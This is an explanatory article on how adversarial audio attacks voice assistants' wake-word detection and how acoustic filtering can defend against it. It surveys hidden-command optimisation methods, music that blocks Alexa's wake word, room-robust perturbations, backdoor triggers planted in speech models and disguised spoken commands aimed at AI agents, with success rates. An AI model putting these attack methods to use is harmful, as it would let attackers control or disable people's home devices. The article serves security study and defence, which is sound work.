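# Using acoustics to protect voice assistants' keyword spotting from adversarial audio

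## Keyword spotting and the sounds that wrongly trigger it

Keyword spotting is the continuous detection of a few fixed words in an audio stream. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Assistant use it to decide when to respond. A small detection program runs on the device all day, and the assistant begins to record a request and act on it only after the program detects the wake word. Over the past decade, researchers have built sounds that trigger this program or prevent it from detecting the wake word, often without anyone in the room recognising a command. These sounds are called adversarial audio, which means sound deliberately built to make a speech model give an output that a human listener would not expect. Most adversarial audio has to travel from a loudspeaker across a room to a microphone, and acoustic defences exploit what is lost or altered on the way.

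In *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues call keyword spotting the primary access control of a voice assistant. It protects the things people connect to their assistants, such as garage doors, lights and credit cards.

### From the microphone to a score

When someone in a kitchen says "Alexa", the microphone picks up the voice and its echoes off walls and furniture. Engineers describe how the room changes the sound with a room impulse response, a function specific to one source position and one microphone position. According to Amazon (2023), an Amazon Echo speaker keeps the sound in a short buffer in temporary memory and continuously overwrites it.

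The raw signal is a poor input for a small model because it contains thousands of numbers a second, few of which help identify the spoken word. The device therefore condenses it into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). It first cuts the signal into frames of 20 to 40 milliseconds, short enough that the speech sound hardly changes within one. A Fourier transform then gives the energy at each frequency in the frame. The device sums these energies through a mel filterbank, a set of filters that sit close together at low frequencies and further apart at high ones, roughly as human hearing resolves pitch. It takes the logarithm of each filter's output, which compresses the gap between loud and quiet. Finally, a discrete cosine transform turns the log energies into the MFCCs, a set of nearly uncorrelated numbers that describe the broad shape of the spectrum.

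A common configuration computes 13 coefficients per frame, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, which reduces one second of sound from 16,000 samples to 1,300 numbers. Because this discards information, many different waveforms produce nearly the same coefficients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that an attacker can search these waveforms for one that people cannot understand.

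López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* that many keyword spotters skip the cosine transform that would produce MFCCs and use the log energies directly, since neural networks can exploit the correlations that the transform removes. These systems perform as well as those that use MFCCs, or better. The difference is minor for an attacker or a defender, because both kinds of feature discard much the same detail.

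A neural network takes consecutive frames and outputs a probability for each of a few classes, such as "Alexa", other speech, and silence or noise. The probabilities sum to one. Many designs give the network more past frames than future ones, because every future frame adds delay.

The network processes overlapping stretches of sound. Without the overlap, a keyword could straddle two stretches and score too low in both. But overlapping makes the outputs noisy, and a single spoken keyword can produce several peaks. Systems therefore usually average each class's probability over a short time and wake the device only when the keyword's average exceeds a threshold. Many also block new triggers for a moment after a detection, so that one "Alexa" does not count twice.

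To score a keyword of several words, one method takes the highest smoothed score for each part within a sliding window and combines these scores by a geometric mean. López-Espejo and colleagues trace this method to the first deep keyword spotter, from 2014. If "OK" peaks at 0.9 and "Google" at 0.4, the phrase scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so a strong match on the first word only partly makes up for a weak match on the second. A later version also requires the parts to peak in the right order, which reduces false alarms.

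### Two models and one threshold

When the score crosses the threshold, an Echo starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful model checks for the wake word again. Amazon's *Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy* gives words that sound like the wake word as the reason for this second check. If the model does not find the wake word, Alexa stops processing the audio and ends the stream, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. For other manufacturers' products with Alexa built in, Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* specify that the stream should include 500 milliseconds of sound from before the wake word, which helps the servers gauge the background noise.

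The work is divided this way because the keyword spotter runs constantly, often on a cheap speaker or a pair of earphones with little memory and power to spare. Full speech recognition would waste both on hours of talk that nobody meant for the assistant. Keyword networks can be tiny. López-Espejo and colleagues describe one with about 12,000 parameters that matched the performance of a predecessor twenty times its size. At four bits per parameter, a precision that has worked well for other keyword models, it would occupy about 6 kilobytes. Networks this small are less accurate, and the cloud model compensates for that.

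The larger model in the cloud can cancel a false activation, in which the assistant wakes although nobody addressed it, because the device sends the audio to the cloud. It cannot correct a false rejection, in which the device misses or refuses a genuine user's keyword, because the device sends nothing and its buffer overwrites the word.

Designers therefore have good reason to set the device's threshold low, but a low threshold also lets more similar-sounding words trigger the device. In an invented example, "Alexa" scores 0.95 when someone says it beside the device, 0.70 from across the kitchen and 0.55 over a running tap, while "Alex" scores 0.65, "a Lexus" 0.60 and a cough 0.10.

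| Device threshold | Genuine keywords missed | False activations on the device | Errors left after a perfect cloud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 misses |
| 0.62 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 miss |
| 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | none |

No threshold separates "Alexa" from all other sounds, because "Alex" scores higher than an "Alexa" spoken over running water. The lowest threshold is still best if the cloud model is perfect.

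In a study by Schönherr and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, cloud verification reduced false activations, but the cloud model still accepted more than half of the sounds that had wrongly triggered the devices. Cancelling an activation also comes too late to fully protect privacy, because the device has already sent some of the household's conversation to the cloud. Designers can't lower the threshold too far either, because a detector that wrongly triggers on one in ten thousand seconds of ordinary sound would activate about nine times in a day's 86,400 seconds.

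### Do assistants still wait for a word?

Assistants have changed a great deal since most of this research appeared, but Alexa, at least, still depends on its wake word, so protecting it is still useful. By default, the device itself detects the wake word and doesn't store or send audio before then, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. A user can also press a button instead of saying the wake word. Amazon's documents cover only Alexa, and Apple and Google may handle this differently.

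Users now need to say the wake word less often. When Amazon introduced Alexa+, its generative AI assistant, in 2025, Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* reported that users need to say "Alexa" only once to start a conversation. Follow Up Mode then accepts further requests without the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+. With the mode off, each follow-up needs the wake word again, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*. On some Echo devices with screens, users can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if they are in view of the camera and facing the screen.

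While Alexa waits for a follow-up, an attacker's sound only has to pass for a further request, without imitating the keyword. A defence that examines only the keyword would miss such an attack. Amazon concedes that Alexa mistakes ordinary speech for requests in this mode, as when someone asks it a question and then turns to speak to another person in the room.

Devices, meanwhile, now do a larger share of the work. PPC Land's *Amazon announces four new Echo devices with custom silicon for Alexa* reported that the AZ3 chip in the Echo Dot Max improves wake-word detection by over 50% compared with earlier Echo devices. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and "improves" could mean fewer misses, fewer false activations or both. In October 2026, Amazon put the AZ3 into its standard $99.99 Echo Dot, with an accelerator that runs AI on the device to filter out background noise and detect conversation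 better (Amazon, 2026). Cheap speakers therefore have more computing capacity for extra checks than they had when López-Espejo and colleagues surveyed the field, though nobody outside Amazon has shown how much of it a security check could use.

### What makes a sound adversarial

*Hidden Voice Commands*, by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, defines the attacker's general problem as finding an input x, from a set A of acceptable inputs, for which a classifier f gives a desired output y, so that f(x) = y. In the paper, A is the set of sounds that a human would not recognise as speech.

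They tested the idea on an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4, with loudspeakers about three metres away in a conference room. The phones responded to a garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials and to a clear one in 36 of 40, while paid listeners understood the garbled version 22% of the time and the clear one 89%. How well the garbling hid a command depended heavily on the phrase, and listeners still understood 94% of the garbled recordings of "call 911". These phones and their software are long out of date, so the success rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but the lasting result is that a machine can accept a command most listeners don't understand.

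Much of the later work starts from an innocent recording, such as a song, and adds a small signal to it. That added signal is the perturbation, written δ. Ahmed and colleagues restate the standard version, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised against a transcription system called Deep Speech:

minimise ℓ(F(s + δ), y) + α · ‖δ‖∞, subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

Here s is the original recording, F is the speech model and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from y, so reducing it pushes the output towards y. The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single sample of the recording. The attacker keeps it below a fixed limit ε, and the weight α sets how much a quieter perturbation matters relative to a more reliable attack.

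The perturbation budget only roughly reflects what people can hear, because they notice a faint hiss in silence but miss a much louder one under a drum. Schönherr and colleagues replaced it with psychoacoustic masking, the principle behind MP3 compression, so that the original sound hides the perturbation. As first published, neither version worked in a real room, because both were designed for audio files that reach the model unaltered.

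A keyword spotter condenses sound in much the same way as a transcriber, but it should be easier to fool. To make Deep Speech output a chosen sentence, an attacker has to steer a whole sequence of characters. To wake an assistant, the attacker only has to push the score of one class among a handful above a threshold for a fraction of a second. The keyword spotter also lacks a language model, the component of a full recogniser that rates how plausible a sequence of words is. But an attacker who wants a command carried out must usually fool the cloud model with the same sound and then deliver the command. The narrow task also helps defenders, who know exactly which word the sound should contain and can check for it in more than one way.

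Preventing a wake-up is even easier, at least in theory. The attacker only has to keep the score for "Alexa" below the threshold. Researchers call this an untargeted attack because it doesn't aim at a chosen output, as a targeted attack does. It only has to fool the small model, because the cloud model never receives the word.

### Who attacks, and through which weakness

Chen and colleagues sort attacks on speech recognition by the component they exploit, from the air in front of the microphone to the software that interprets the words. They also classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows every detail, a grey-box attacker knows some of the components, and a black-box attacker can only observe how the system responds. Both distinctions matter for defence because a check on one component may not protect another, and a check that stops an outsider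 may fail against someone who has studied it.

Accidental sound-alikes, such as "Alex" for "Alexa", sometimes wake a device simply because its small model is imprecise. Ahmed and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Dubois and colleagues played recorded media to assistants and counted 0.95 false activations per hour, and Schönherr and colleagues collected more than 1,000 English phrases that sound like commercial wake words. Both groups found that the same phrase does not always wake the same device. The adversary in this case is passive and gets access afterwards to the recordings, which can last up to a minute. It might be an intruder on the company's servers or a contractor who transcribes the clips. Ahmed and colleagues also include the cloud operator, which may train models on conversations that nobody agreed to share. An active attacker could also use a published list of sound-alikes,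 and would need only a loudspeaker within range.

Perturbations hidden in music exploit the neural network that detects the keyword. The attacker can be far away and never learn who the victims are, because people play the altered audio at home from YouTube, SoundCloud or television. One recording may reach many homes. Ahmed and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the keyword model's parameters and the defence around it but has no physical access to the device, since an attacker with access could simply say the keyword.

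That assumption is generous to the attacker and sensible for testing a defence. How much a real attacker could do without the parameters depends on transferability, the degree to which a perturbation made for one model also fools another. Hadi Abdullah and colleagues concluded that transfer between speech recognisers almost always fails. Chen and colleagues disagree, and released examples made with Deep Speech that also fooled Microsoft's commercial recogniser. They attribute the earlier failures to attack audio that carried the target phrase too weakly. The dispute is about full transcription, so it doesn't settle how well perturbations transfer between keyword models.

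Sounds that block the wake word exploit the same weakness to deny service to the user, perhaps to keep someone from calling for help or locking a door. The sound has to be playing while the user speaks, so the attacker needs a loudspeaker in or near the room, or music that the victim leaves on. The attacker also cannot know in advance who will say the word, or how, and so needs a universal perturbation, which works when added to any recording. This is harder to make than a perturbation fitted to a single known song, which offsets some of the advantage of having to fool only one model.

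Replayed and synthetic speech can trigger a keyword spotter without making it misrecognize anything, because the sound really does contain "Alexa", either recorded from a person or produced by a speech generator. The spotter checks which word was said but not whether a person or a loudspeaker produced it. A cloud check doesn't help if it also looks only for the word. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations by Diao and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues, in which malicious apps controlled a smartphone by playing commands. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a loudspeaker within earshot, which can be the victim's own phone or television. The drawback for the attacker is that people also understand the command, so an owner who overhears it can cancel it.

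Ultrasound and light attacks exploit imperfections in the microphone that turn a signal nobody can hear into an electrical signal that resembles speech. Sugawara and colleagues did this with a laser. The attacker needs special equipment and a path from that equipment to the device, but not the keyword model's parameters. Ahmed and colleagues leave these attacks out of their threat model because the keyword spotter makes no error. It receives what looks like a spoken keyword and correctly detects one, so improving the model would not help, and the evidence of tampering has to come from the signal or the hardware.

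## What happens to an attack sound between loudspeaker and microphone

An attacker who edits an audio file controls every sample in it, but loses that control when a loudspeaker plays the file, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound before it reaches the keyword spotter. Physical constraints are the limits that propagation, the sound source and the recording hardware set on the signals an attacker can deliver.

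The physical limits on an attack sound differ from the mathematical budget ‖δ‖∞ < ε, and a perturbation can satisfy the budget but break the physical limits, or the reverse. Researchers choose ε, usually to keep the perturbation hard to hear, but attackers don't choose the echoes in the room where the sound plays.

Suppose a phone plays an attack sound half a metre from a voice assistant, and the owner speaks from four metres away. In open air, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Four metres is three doublings of half a metre, so the phone can play the attack about 18 dB more quietly than the owner speaks, and the sound will still reach the microphone at the same level. A quiet attack can therefore greatly change the recording.

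A tiny change to a file may be impossible to deliver through the air, and ε, the limit on the change's size, doesn't measure that difficulty. Suppose the perturbation has to cancel a 4,000 Hz component of someone's voice. Sound travels 4.3 cm in half a cycle of that tone, so if the person leans 4.3 cm towards the microphone, the perturbation reinforces the component instead of cancelling it.

*Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) attacked Alexa's wake word under a limit closer to the physical one. The perturbation had to be a sequence of guitar-like notes, and the program could adjust only the pitch and volume of each note. The music could change the recorded waveform a great deal, but an ordinary laptop could play it.

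### From the loudspeaker to the recording

A small loudspeaker reproduces deep bass weakly, so little of what an attacker puts there reaches the room. It also has a maximum level. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) attacked the transcription system Kaldi and had to leave some files out of the playback tests because the added signal exceeded the largest value the audio could hold. Loudspeakers also differ. Li and colleagues tried three and got the best results from a MacBook Pro, but an attacker who spreads a perturbation through broadcasts can't choose which loudspeakers people use.

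The sound then weakens with distance, while noise near the microphone stays just as loud. A perturbation that arrives at 50 dB from one metre away arrives at about 38 dB from four metres, below the 40 dB hum of a refrigerator. Indoors the loss is usually smaller because reflections from the walls add to the direct sound.

Those reflections also change the shape of the sound. Each one adds a delayed and usually weaker copy, and the room impulse response h lists the delay and strength of every copy. With s for the original recording, δ for the perturbation and w for background noise, the microphone receives

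r(n) = Σₘ h(m) · [s(n − m) + δ(n − m)] + w(n)

or, in shorthand, r = (s + δ) ∗ h + w. The asterisk stands for convolution, which is the sum of delayed and scaled copies in the longer formula. If the only echo is half as strong as the direct sound and arrives two samples later, then h = (1, 0, 0.5), and a perturbation of (2, −1) arrives as (2, −1, 1, −0.5). The keyword spotter receives δ ∗ h instead of δ, and the pattern that fooled the model in the file may be gone.

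The response h depends on the size of the room, the furniture, the people in it and the exact positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone. Schönherr and colleagues consider it practically impossible to predict exactly. When an attacker's music interferes with a live voice, the recording depends on two unknown responses, because the voice and the music come from different places: r = s ∗ h₁ + δ ∗ h₂ + w.

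The frequency responses of the microphone and loudspeaker can both be treated as part of h, provided that neither device distorts. The formula does not hold for an overdriven loudspeaker, because convolution cannot describe clipping.

The attacker also doesn't know where in the sound the device will begin a frame. If the device starts a new frame every 160 samples, there are 160 possible alignments, and an attack fitted to one may fail at the others. Dörr and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020, according to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023).

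### One reflection, worked through

If a loudspeaker is 3 m from a microphone and a wall creates a reflected path 4.5 m long, the reflection travels 1.5 m farther than the direct sound. At about 343 metres per second, it arrives about 4.4 milliseconds later. A tone and its reflection arrive in step and reinforce each other if a whole number of the tone's cycles fits into that delay, and they partly cancel if half a cycle is left over.

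Write τ for the delay and a for the strength of the reflection relative to the direct sound. The path then multiplies a tone of frequency f by

|H(f)| = √(1 + a² + 2a · cos(2πfτ))

The combined level of the direct and reflected sound is lowest at f = 1/(2τ), 3/(2τ), 5/(2τ) and so on, where τ is the reflection's delay. The first notch is near 114 Hz, and the others follow every 229 Hz, at about 343, 572 and 800 Hz. With a perfectly reflecting wall, the reflection's relative amplitude a is 3/4.5, or about 0.67, because sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance. Each notch is then 9.5 dB below the direct sound alone, and each peak is 4.4 dB above it. A curtain on the wall would make the notches shallower and the peaks lower.

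If the microphone moves about 35 cm, so that the direct path grows to 3.2 m and the reflected path shrinks to 4.4 m, the difference between them falls to 1.2 m and the delay to 3.5 milliseconds. The notches move to about 143 Hz and every 286 Hz above it.

| Frequency | Level at the first position | Level after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 114 Hz | −9.5 dB | −4.5 dB |
| 343 Hz | −9.5 dB | +3.0 dB |
| 429 Hz | +3.8 dB | −11.3 dB |
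| 572 Hz | −9.5 dB | +4.7 dB |
| 800 Hz | −9.5 dB | +3.0 dB |

The levels are relative to the direct sound alone at each position. At 572 Hz a notch has become a peak, at 429 Hz a peak has become a notch, and the balance between the two frequencies has shifted by 29 dB. A real room has many reflections, so its response is far more uneven than this. A keyword spotter's mel filters smooth out some of the unevenness at high frequencies, where each filter spans several notches and peaks, but the low-frequency filters are narrow enough for a single notch to affect their output.

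Ordinary speech passes through the same notches but usually remains recognisable. In a test reported in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), smartphones recorded clean speech from a loudspeaker, and a recogniser got only 7.45% of the words wrong. Developers can train recognisers on speech with the echoes of many rooms added, but a perturbation often depends on finer details that the model has not been trained to recover.

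### Optimising for many rooms at once

Attackers respond by making the perturbation work in many simulated rooms instead of in a file. The method, expectation over transformation, comes from image recognition. Athalye and colleagues used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the attacker replaces the angles with rooms and looks for a δ that minimises

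E[ℓ(F((s + δ) ∗ h + w), y)] + α · ‖δ‖

The symbols F, y, ℓ and α keep their earlier meanings, and E is the average over random room responses h and random noise w. The attacker's program picks some rooms at random, simulates what a microphone would record in each, and adjusts δ to reduce the average error. It then repeats this with more rooms.

The rooms can be real or simulated. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) used 615 recorded impulse responses from several databases, while *Imperio* simulated box-shaped rooms of random size and reverberation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect people's speech from unwanted transcription, also averages over 615 recorded responses. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes the perturbation itself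 to resemble reverberation.

A high average score across rooms doesn't guarantee that an attack will work in any particular room. Suppose a perturbation gives "Alexa" a score of 0.9 in nine rooms and 0.2 in the tenth. The average is 0.83, well above a threshold of 0.62, but the attack fails in the tenth room. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average m exceeds the threshold t, the attack works in at least (m − t)/(1 − t) of the rooms. In this example, the formula gives at least 55% of rooms, but it doesn't identify which ones.

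A low average score doesn't show that the defender is safe either. The share of rooms in which an attack works can be as high as m/t, so an attack with an average score of 0.30 could still succeed in up to 48% of them. Both bounds also apply only to the simulated rooms, and the victim's room may be unlike any of them.

Ettenhofer and colleagues measured how badly a perturbation can overfit to the rooms it was made for. They used the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the number of words in a reference text. The reference was the attacker's target phrase, so a low rate means a strong attack. In simulated tests, the error rate was 82% for perturbations made with a fixed pool of 32 varied rooms, 48% with a pool of 128, and 11% with fresh rooms at every step. Over the air, all three had error rates of 95% or more.

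### Hidden phrases in real rooms

The early over-the-air experiments seem to contradict one another, partly because the researchers counted success differently. Yakura and Sakuma hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, then played the clips to Deep Speech from half a metre away in a meeting room. For each of the six combinations of phrase and music, they found a file that Deep Speech transcribed exactly as the hidden phrase in all ten plays through a loudspeaker, and in all ten when they broadcast it to a portable radio in the same room.

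That 100% overstates how reliable the files are. To find them, they played about 500 intermediate versions ten times each for a single combination, which took more than 18 hours, and then reported versions that had never failed. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20, so a long search can easily turn up a few perfect scores. The search also requires hours of access to a room like the victim's.

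Their comparison with and without simulated rooms is more useful. With room simulation, the perturbation for "hello world" was 9.3 dB weaker than the Bach clip and 11.8 dB weaker than the pop song. Without it, the perturbation had to be about 4 dB stronger than the music, which took roughly 22 times as much power as with simulation for the Bach clip and 36 times as much for the pop song. "Ok google", the only wake phrase of the three, needed the strongest perturbation in both clips. In the Bach clip it was almost as strong as the music, though a weaker one might be enough to trigger a keyword spotter.

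*Imperio* had a harder test and a much lower success rate. Schönherr and colleagues made 20 files for each setting, played each usable file five times from about 3 m away in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, and counted the files that Kaldi could transcribe without a wrong word. When sound took 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, up to five of the 20 files worked. When it took 0.65 seconds, two of the files made with long simulated responses worked, and none of those made with short ones did.

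They also tried a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, at distances of roughly 2 to 4 m. With a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone, two of the 20 files worked in the lecture room, one in the meeting room and one in the office, or four of 60 in total. With furniture or a wall in the way, one of 60 worked, played from a loudspeaker outside the office with the door open. Blocking the direct sound evidently makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

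Distance had a less regular effect. The error rate generally rose as the microphone moved from 1 m to 6 m away, but the rise slowed beyond about 2 m for files that used psychoacoustic masking to hide the perturbation. Without masking, the rate fell at larger distances. Reflections may partly explain this, since they dominate the sound far from the loudspeaker and make its level depend less on distance.

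According to the paper, a perturbation made for rooms in general works better than one adapted to the target room. The error rates support this for speech, music and birdsong, but each method succeeded completely on six of 60 files. For an attacker who needs the whole phrase, knowing the room therefore made no visible difference in that experiment.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found that knowing the room helped. They used 50 recorded utterances and four target phrases, and played each file ten times in a small office. Their combined method, meant to make a perturbation both robust and hard to hear, had an error rate of 26% in simulated rooms. Across half a metre of real air the rate was 97%, and they never got the complete target phrase. When they didn't try to hide the perturbation, the error rate was still 95% at half a metre, 98% at 2 m and 99% at 3 m.

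They then narrowed the reverberation times in the simulation until they found the range that worked best in their office. For the phrase "please open the door", the error rate fell from 95% to 75%, and 8.4% of playbacks succeeded completely. Two of the 50 files succeeded every time. Ettenhofer and colleagues caution that their results are hardly comparable with those of *Imperio*, because the recognisers, loudspeakers, microphones and rooms all differed. The gap between 26% in simulation and 97% in the office is still a good reason to distrust attacks tested only in simulated rooms.

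They suspect that their simulation failed because it left out the loudspeaker and the microphone. A later experiment fits that explanation. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played attack files from a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop at an unstated distance, ten times per setting. When the simulation included every part of the path, four of ten plays produced the exact target.

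| Left out of the simulation | Exact successes | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Loudspeaker and microphone response | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Random time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| Room reflections | 0 of 10 | 87% |

The difference between four and two successes could easily be luck, but the jump to 87% without room reflections is too large to dismiss as luck. Protopopov concedes that the successful perturbation was still audible as noise.

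### Music that stops an Echo from waking

The experiment closest to keyword spotting is also the most worrying for defenders. Li and colleagues wanted to stop Alexa from detecting its wake word. They built their own version of the wake-word model from Amazon's publications, composed music that kept this model from detecting the word in simulated rooms, and then played the music to a real Amazon Echo in a home.

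In the main test, the Echo's recall, the share of spoken wake words it detected, fell from 92% to 10%. The paper's headline figure, the F1 score, fell from 0.925 to 0.110. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of detections that are correct. The lower score is hard to interpret, because a precision of 0.11 would mean about eight false detections for every correct one, yet Li and colleagues write that false detections were uncommon.

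Their counts of individual wake-ups are clearer. A man and a woman said "Alexa" at about 70 dBA, a sound level weighted for human hearing, from three distances between 1.3 and 3.1 m. The researchers also varied the angle between the speaker and the laptop playing the music. Added up over all those positions, the Echo woke this often in 90 attempts:

| Level of the music | Laptop at 1.4 m | Laptop at 1.9 m | Laptop at 2.3 m |
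|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 60 dBA | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 dBA | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40 dBA | 33 | 35 | 39 |

Distance and level both affect the attack, as physics predicts, but even attack music 30 dB quieter than the voice stopped more than half of the wake-ups. Loudness alone doesn't explain the effect, because the Echo woke in 89 of 90 attempts with ordinary guitar music playing at 70 dBA from 2.3 m, and in 86 with random notes from the same synthesiser.

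The Echo woke every time when the music began a second after the wake word, and never when it began a second before. With continuous music from the same distance and at the same level, the Echo woke four times in 90, compared with 14 in the main series. That difference gives some idea of how much such counts vary between sessions.

The music lost its effect when Li and colleagues left room responses out of the simulation. Their simulation formula was crude but evidently good enough. It passed the voice and the music through the same room response, although they came from different places. The result also bears on the dispute about transferability. The researchers had no access to the Echo's own model, yet a perturbation made for one keyword spotter carried over to another of similar design.

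The background noise was only 20 dBA, which is quieter than most homes, and the test involved two speakers and a 2019 device. Amazon has since changed its hardware and presumably its models, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of a current Echo's failure rate. But they do show that a room offers much less protection against blocking than against planting a phrase, because a planted phrase has to reach the microphone intact.

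### How much protection the path gives today

Some attacks since 2025 have weakened less in the air than the early perturbations did. In the *Beyond Waveform Robustness* test, the recogniser got 78% of the spoken words wrong when phones recorded altered speech from a loudspeaker. A higher error rate means a stronger attack. The same kind of attack produced a rate of 75% on a standard set of files fed directly to the recogniser, which suggests that playback hardly weakened it.

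A likely reason is that this attack changes features of the speech and regenerates the whole utterance, rather than adding a faint signal to the waveform, so the alteration sits in the parts of speech that rooms tend to leave intact. The playback test, which the paper calls preliminary, used 100 utterances from three people. The method can't block a wake word spoken live, because an attacker can regenerate a recording but not the word that a person in the room is saying at that moment. The attack was also untargeted, so the result doesn't extend to making a device detect "Alexa".

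Attacks that contain real speech also travel well, so propagation alone can't stop them. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played disguised commands to AI agents while a user was talking. Success generally fell with distance, but commands in a foreign language, in dialect or at an unusual speed still worked comparatively well beyond 2 m.

The path from loudspeaker to microphone is an even weaker defence when the attacker has tampered with the model during training so that it reacts to a secret sound, called a trigger. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), a trigger played from 1 m away raised a recogniser's word error rate to at least 80%, although the trigger had a stronger effect when supplied as a file. *GhostWord* (2026) reports 82.5% success on one tampered recogniser at about 1.5 m in a small office. These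 attackers can train the model to respond to a sound that is still recognisable after playback, whereas an attacker facing an untampered model has to find a sound that still fools it after playback.

Most of these tests still take place at close range. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which collects attacks on voice authentication, recorded them 0.3 m from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack on speaker verification that succeeded 98% of the time in simulation and 50% in playback. None of these recent experiments tested the keyword spotter of a current home assistant at normal living-room distances, so nobody has replaced the old figures for "Alexa", which are now out of date.

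The path from loudspeaker to microphone is a substantial obstacle to a perturbation meant to plant a phrase. Ignoring reverberation multiplied the power that Yakura and Sakuma needed, and the path stopped 56 of the 60 *Imperio* files in ordinary rooms even though they were designed with it in mind. An attacker who needs one particular device to respond on the first attempt would probably fail.

An attacker who can try many files or reach many homes has better odds. As an illustration, if a broadcast worked in the same share of homes as the *Imperio* files did in those three rooms, it would succeed in about 670 of 10,000. The 2020 attack Devil's Whisper also worked on commercial devices, although people could make out its hidden phrases. A designer who relies on the room alone can't control these odds, which change whenever someone moves a chair or the attacker improves the simulation. But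 an attack sound needs a stronger perturbation to work in a room, which gives an upstream check more to detect.

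## Filtering sound before it reaches the keyword model

An upstream check is a filter or test that a device applies to a sound before it accepts the keyword model's decision. Some checks filter every sound, for example by cutting the highest and lowest frequencies or by compressing and decompressing the recording. Filtering also slightly changes a genuine "Alexa", so designers usually have to retrain the keyword model on filtered speech.

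Other checks reject a sound if it looks suspicious. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) does this for speech recognisers without retraining them, using the fact that certain kinds of processing tend to disrupt adversarial audio. Such a test leaves genuine speech unaltered but can reject it by mistake.

A second model can also check each activation and veto it, as Amazon's cloud verification does. If each of two models accepts 95% of genuine keywords, both together accept between 90% and 95%, depending on whether they miss the same utterances. If each accepts 20% of attack sounds, anywhere from none to 20% could pass both. A second model is therefore most useful when the two make different mistakes.

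A filter can undo the effect of a sound that blocks the wake word, if it removes enough of that sound and keeps enough of the voice. A test or veto can't restore a wake word that the keyword model missed, and neither can Amazon's cloud model.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

The best-studied filters are based on the limits of human hearing. Every frequency has a hearing threshold, the lowest level at which people can hear it in silence, and these thresholds are much higher for very low and very high tones. Other sounds raise them further. A loud tone at 1,000 Hz hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies. After a loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover before it can hear a faint one. A loud sound can even hide a faint one that comes just before it, though this effect is much weaker. These effects are called psychoacoustic masking.

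Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking to conceal commands. With the model of hearing that MP3 compression uses to discard inaudible sound, they calculated a threshold H(t, k) for each moment t and frequency k in a recording, and then tried to keep the level D(t, k) of their changes below it:

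D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k)

Staying under the thresholds made the attack harder. In one series of tests on the transcription system Kaldi, the word error rate against the attacker's target phrase was 1.4% without the thresholds and 64% with a loosened version of them. Better timing of the hidden phrase reduced the 64% to 36%. The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from a setting that let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a wider margin. All these figures are for files fed directly to Kaldi.

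People did not understand the hidden commands. In a soundproofed chamber, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered speech almost equally well, with error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%. When they heard the perturbation alone, none of them recognised any speech in it. But the changes were perceptible. In a separate test with 30 people, those who could compare the versions directly usually rated the original's sound quality higher. Perturbations were easier to hide in music than in speech.

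Schönherr and colleagues also considered MP3 compression as a defence. After they compressed their attack files, Kaldi no longer transcribed the hidden phrase correctly, but it didn't transcribe the original speech correctly either. They expected training a recogniser on MP3 audio would only move the weakness into the audible part of the sound.

### Making the attack audible

Three years later, some of the same researchers designed a defence to produce that shift. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accepted that attackers would always find adversarial audio and tried to ensure that people could hear it. Their system removes sound that people can't hear, and they retrain the recogniser on what remains.

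It keeps a component of the sound only if its level S(n, k), at time n and frequency k, satisfies

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

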